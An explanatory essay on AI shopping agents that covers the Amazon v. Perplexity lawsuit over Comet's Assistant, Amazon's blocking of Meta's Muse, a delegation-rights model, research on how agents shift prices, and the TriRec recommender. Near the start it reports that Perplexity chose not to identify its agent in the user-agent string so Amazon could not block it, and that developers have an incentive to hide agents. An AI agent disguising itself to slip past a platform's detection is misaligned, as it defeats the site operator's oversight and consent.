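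The agent can work in the user's own browser, where the user is already logged in. It can then see what the user sees, including past orders, and buy things. Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an optional agent of this kind called the Assistant. *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), the appeals court opinion in Amazon's lawsuit over Comet, describes how the Assistant handles a user's request for a garlic press. It takes screenshots of the Amazon page and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

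Such an agent looks much like its user to the shop. Software can identify itself in the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends with each request, but Perplexity chose not to identify the Assistant there. Doing so would have let Amazon block it. When an agent does not identify itself, a shop has to look for signs such as clicking faster than a person could. It can then slow a suspected agent down with puzzles that are hard for software, or close the user's account. Agents that identify themselves are therefore the easiest to block, which gives developers an incentive to hide them.

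An official interface is a channel the platform offers to other companies' software. It is more reliable than reading web pages, which change without notice, and on Bluesky it is open to anyone. Elsewhere the platform usually decides what data to provide, how many requests to allow and what to charge. In 2023 Reddit began charging 24 cents per thousand requests, and the developer of Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, closed it after estimating the bill at about $20 million a year. At that price, the eight pages Sato's AgentRecommender opens would cost about a fifth of a cent. A shopping agent could afford this, but an app that people scroll all day might not be able to.

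The agent's operator can also run a crawler, software that collects public pages automatically, from its own servers without logging in. A platform can list unwanted crawlers in robots.txt, a public file that asks automated software to stay away, and refuse requests from those that ignore it. Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025) reported in August that Amazon had added six AI crawlers to its file. By November, Amazon had also listed the software that ChatGPT uses to fetch live information, according to Modern Retail (2025). The November addition matters more for recommendations, because a model trained on old pages may still identify sturdy presses but can't supply today's price.

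### How Amazon v. Perplexity unfolded

Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not use Amazon's store. Amazon repeated this after the launch and sued in November 2025. Its terms at the time forbade "any use of data mining, robots, or similar" tools, according to Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*. But the lawsuit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law from the 1980s, and a similar California law.

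To win under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. On 9 March 2026, a federal judge in California found this likely enough to order Perplexity to stop Comet from shopping on Amazon (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots*, 2026). Harvard JOLT Digest explains that, under the judge's reasoning, a customer could let Comet into their account, but Perplexity also needed Amazon's permission, which Amazon had withdrawn.

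The ban never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold during the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers itself. He added that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy", according to Stockopedia.

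On 4 August, Tung and two other judges lifted the ban. Later that month Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called Comet's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court refused to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

### Who "accesses" the site

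The appeals court needed only the first part of the legal test, which asks whether Perplexity accessed Amazon's computers at all. Judge Smith reasoned as follows:

1. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation. The Assistant is software, so it can't be the one that does the accessing.
2. Somebody must therefore be using it as a tool to enter Amazon's computers, either Perplexity or the user.
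3. Only the browser on the user's computer exchanges data with Amazon. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends back instructions, and neither of these amounts to entering Amazon's servers.
4. The user is therefore the one who accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

Amazon had argued that the Assistant chooses its own steps under the direction of Perplexity's servers, unlike an ordinary browser that only fills in an address. Amazon also relied on a 2016 case in which the same court held a company liable for causing messages to go out through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook had told it to stop. Smith replied that the earlier decision had assumed access without discussing it.

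The court was also cautious because judges resolve ambiguities in mainly criminal laws against liability, and because Amazon's interpretation might have made customers accomplices to a crime for using Comet.

This is a sensible reading of a law against hacking, but it depends heavily on how Comet works. If Perplexity ran the browser on its own servers, the same request could lead to the same clicks and purchase, but Perplexity's machines would contact Amazon's directly. The opinion does not decide whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself is accessing the platform. In the western United States, a developer therefore has a stronger defence against hacking claims if the agent runs on the user's computer.

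### Terms of service, and the block on Muse

The ruling concerned only a temporary ban, so the court decided what Amazon was likely to prove, and the rest of the lawsuit can continue. The court did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws. A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with its customers.

Amazon soon turned to those terms. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the company filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. There appears to have been no ruling on the complaint by early December. The August decision rests on the finding that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so evidence against that finding could also reopen the question of access.

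Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) lists Amazon's reasons as security, privacy and transparency. Amazon showed Muse's users a popup saying that an unauthorised agent violated terms "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon also plans to block shopping agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). In February, eBay banned agents that place orders without human review, according to Swipe Insight's *Amazon and eBay block third-party AI tools*.

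Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' passwords. Meta says Muse can use a stored password without seeing it. Amazon's concern about passwords is reasonable, since an agent that holds them is a tempting target. Its complaint that agents bypass the personalisation built into its pages is much weaker from a shopper's point of view, because a user-side agent is meant to bypass it. According to FindLaw, Perplexity argued that Amazon worries more about shoppers seeing fewer advertisements than about security, which Amazon disputes.

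The two sides also disagree about what an agent is. Amazon compares Muse to a food-delivery app and says such apps should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The Ninth Circuit treated Comet's Assistant as the customer's own tool. Amazon's comparison fits a company that stores passwords and takes a commission better than it fits software that runs on the user's own computer and follows the user's instructions.

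In the EU, the Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers such as Amazon to give users, and third parties they authorise, free and continuous access to the data those users provide or generate. An agent could use this right to obtain a user's purchase history without logging in as the user. But the right covers only the user's own data, so it would not let the agent search the catalogue or place an order.

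An agent that Amazon has blocked can still compare presses using other shops and independent reviews, then leave its user to buy the one it recommends on Amazon. This takes the user a minute and lets Amazon promote something else before the purchase.

### When a right to delegate helps

If courts leave agents' access to contracts, platforms will decide which agents may enter. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose a limited right for users instead. Users could let an agent do only what they may already do in their own accounts, and could withdraw the permission at any time.

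Their argument begins with the hold-up problem, which arises when one party can demand a share of the return on another's investment after the money is spent. In an invented example, adapting an agent to a shop costs its developer and user $6 and creates $10 of value. If the shop can block the agent, it can wait until they have spent the $6 and then bargain over the $10. An even split would leave them $5, less than they spent, so they never adapt the agent.

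With a right to delegate, the agent might produce $8 of value even if the shop refuses to cooperate. The parties then bargain only over the remaining $2. The developer and user receive $9, so the project is worth starting.

The same right can weaken investment in safety. Suppose the agent causes $5 of harm through leaked data and overloaded servers, and the developer and user bear only $1 of it. Safeguards that cost $2 would prevent all the harm, but the developer and user won't spend $2 to save $1. Zhang and Xu propose protecting only agents that pass certification. Platforms could then block agents without safeguards again, so the developer pays for the safeguards and still has a net gain.

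| Who controls access | What happens | Net value to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | Nobody builds the agent | $0 |
| The user | The agent runs without safeguards | −$1 |
| The user, if the agent is certified | The agent runs with safeguards | +$2 |

Zhang and Xu conclude that user control works better where most of the value comes from the user's and developer's efforts, and that platform control works better where the main danger is to other people, as on a social network where an agent can read friends' private posts. Their simulations illustrate the model and don't estimate the effects of any real dispute.

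The effect of certification would depend largely on who writes the standard. Zhang and Xu consider bypassing advertising and ranking a legitimate reason for a platform to regulate agents. If the standard treated such bypassing as a harm, an agent could pass only by leaving the platform's influence in place. Limits on data use, request rates and purchases without approval would protect the shop and other customers without requiring agents to preserve that influence.

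### What agents do to prices

Even an agent with full access and perfect loyalty can leave some shoppers worse off, because sellers change their prices in response. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models this with three products of high, middle and low quality. A platform hosts two of them and earns a commission on their sales. The third is sold elsewhere, so shoppers without AI don't compare it with the other two.

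The platform can offer AI in two forms, assistance and delegation. In both, the AI has access to all three products and to each shopper's tastes. With assistance, the AI shows each shopper the two products that suit them best, and the shopper chooses. With delegation, the AI picks the best one, and the shopper only approves the purchase. Shoppers who compare products themselves give too much weight to price or quality, whichever stands out more.

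Wider comparison can push prices up, because a seller charges everyone the same price. Suppose the AI shows a middling press to 60 keen cooks who would pay $20 and to 40 thrifty ones who would pay only $11. The seller takes in $1,200 if it charges $20 and sells only to the keen cooks, but $1,100 if it charges $11 and sells to all 100. It therefore keeps the price at $20, and the thrifty cooks don't buy the press even though the AI has shown it to them.

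Guo and colleagues also find what they call an alignment paradox. An assistant can rank products accurately and still lead its user to a worse purchase, as in this invented example:

| Press | Worth to the shopper | Price before AI | Price with an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | $40 | $20 | $19 |
| Middle | $34 | Not shown | $15 |
| Basic | $15 | $8 | $7 |

Before AI, the shopper compares the premium press with the basic one. The difference in quality stands out, so they buy the premium press and gain $20 of value beyond its price. The assistant then correctly shows the premium and middle presses, in that order. These are close in quality, so the shopper now focuses on price. If they give quality only 60 percent of its true weight, the premium press seems worth $5 more than its price and the middle one $5.40 more. They buy the middle press and gain $19, a dollar less than before,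 even though the premium press has become cheaper.

Delegation avoids this mistake, but it can raise prices too. When a platform hosts the high- and middle-quality products, shoppers without AI underrate the difference between them, which keeps prices down. An agent accounts for the full difference, so the sellers compete less fiercely, and the prices of both hosted products can rise if the low-quality product is a poor substitute.

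Without AI, the platform prefers to host the high- and low-quality products because they compete less with each other. With AI, shoppers can reach all three products whatever the platform hosts, so the platform does best by hosting the two most profitable ones, the high- and middle-quality products, and collecting commission on them. It then earns at least as much under delegation as under assistance. But both the platform and shoppers as a group can end up worse off than under the platform's best choice without AI, partly because the platform earns no commission on the outside seller's sales.

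The model has no sponsored placements or house brands, and the platform supplies a completely faithful AI. It therefore provides little evidence about whether an agent can resist a biased platform, and it can't explain why Amazon blocks Muse. The lesson for builders is that an agent that shortlists two products should state the difference in the user's own terms, such as "$4 cheaper, but you would value the better hinge at $6", so that the price doesn't decide the choice just because it stands out.

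### The case for new sellers

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2026) object to purely user-centred agents even when prices stay the same. In *Breaking User-Centric Agency*, they argue that such agents give little weight to sellers' interests, so already popular products get most of the exposure and new ones stay unseen. They expect the makers of new products to give up, which also harms users by leaving them with fewer good products and less variety. They call this way of deciding "inherently unsustainable" in a market with several sides.

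Their alternative, TriRec, works in two stages. First, a language model writes a pitch for each candidate, tailored to the user. A CD player's pitch might stress sound quality to a musician and simple controls to an older person. A second model, acting for the user, scores the pitched items from 0 to 10. The platform then fills the list from the top, and at each place it picks the item with the highest value of

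(a × relevance + (1 − a) × fairness gain) × (expected clicks)¹⁰.

Relevance is the user model's score, and all the terms are rescaled so they can be combined. The weight a is 1 for the first place and decreases for lower places, so fairness does not affect which item is ranked first. To measure the fairness gain, the platform divides items into eight groups by popularity and checks how far the new item would move each group's share of exposure towards a target.

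In tests on two Amazon datasets and two others, each with 2,000 users, TriRec ranked the correct item higher than the best competing method did. On a 100-point scale, it led by 9.2 points for young-adult books, 5.3 for films and 3.3 for games. Its 1.3-point lead for CDs could be due to chance.

A separate test on CDs, with 50 candidates per user, examined how the pitches help items with no interactions in the training data. Exposure here means these items' share of the top ten places, with higher places counting for more.

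| What the user's model read | Exposure of unseen items | Ranking score when the correct item was unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Raw product data | 5.68% | 19 |
| A general pitch | 7.62% | 24 |
| A pitch tailored to the user | 8.16% | 25 |

The 43.6 percent increase that the paper reports is a rise from 5.68 to 8.16 percent, or about 2.5 percentage points. Most of it came from a well-written description that was the same for everyone.

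Tailoring the pitches to each user gave the unseen items a little more exposure but did not measurably improve the ranking for users. It made every candidate look more suitable, which narrowed the gap between the correct item and the rest. A builder who wants to help new sellers therefore has little reason to let them tailor their pitches, which would also require showing them the user's profile.

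"Unseen" items may also include well-known ones. The CD data covers 33,042 items but only 41,901 interactions, so a famous album would count as unseen if it didn't appear in the training data for the 2,000 sampled users. The test therefore shows that good descriptions help items with no record in the training data, but not that they help unknown sellers. It also doesn't follow sellers over time, so it doesn't test the argument that they give up and leave.

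### Who sets the exposure budget

TriRec leaves the platform in control of what Gong and colleagues call the exposure budget. They don't want items to bid for their own exposure, because sellers would exaggerate and nobody could audit the result. But user-side agents are meant to counter the platform's control of exposure. TriRec's platform has no advertising or house brand and uses that control only to spread exposure and raise expected clicks. A real shop could run the same method with a target that reserves a third of all exposure for its own brand. The user would see only the finished list and could not tell which target the shop had used.

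The researchers' target is each group's past share of exposure, which they acknowledge carries the old popularity bias forward. A platform that meets this target perfectly keeps exposure as concentrated as before.

A user-side agent could adopt the more useful half of TriRec, its product pitches, without the platform. Limiting the pitches to facts in the catalogue cut strong exaggeration from 8.5 to 0.5 percent of pitches for CDs and from 17 to 2 percent for films, while keeping about 90 percent of the improvement in ranking unseen items. An agent can write such pitches itself, in the same format for every product, so a new seller with a clumsy listing competes on equal terms. Nobody has yet tested this approach without the platform's second stage.

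The platform's one real advantage is that it can see everyone's lists. Suppose a thousand people ask for a garlic press and five presses suit them almost equally well. If all their agents run on the same model and it ranks one press slightly higher, that press's seller could make all thousand sales, and no single agent would detect the imbalance. An agent can reduce this problem by choosing at random among products it can't meaningfully separate. Each of the five sellers would then make about 200 sales, buyers would be served almost as well, and no one would have to set an exposure budget.
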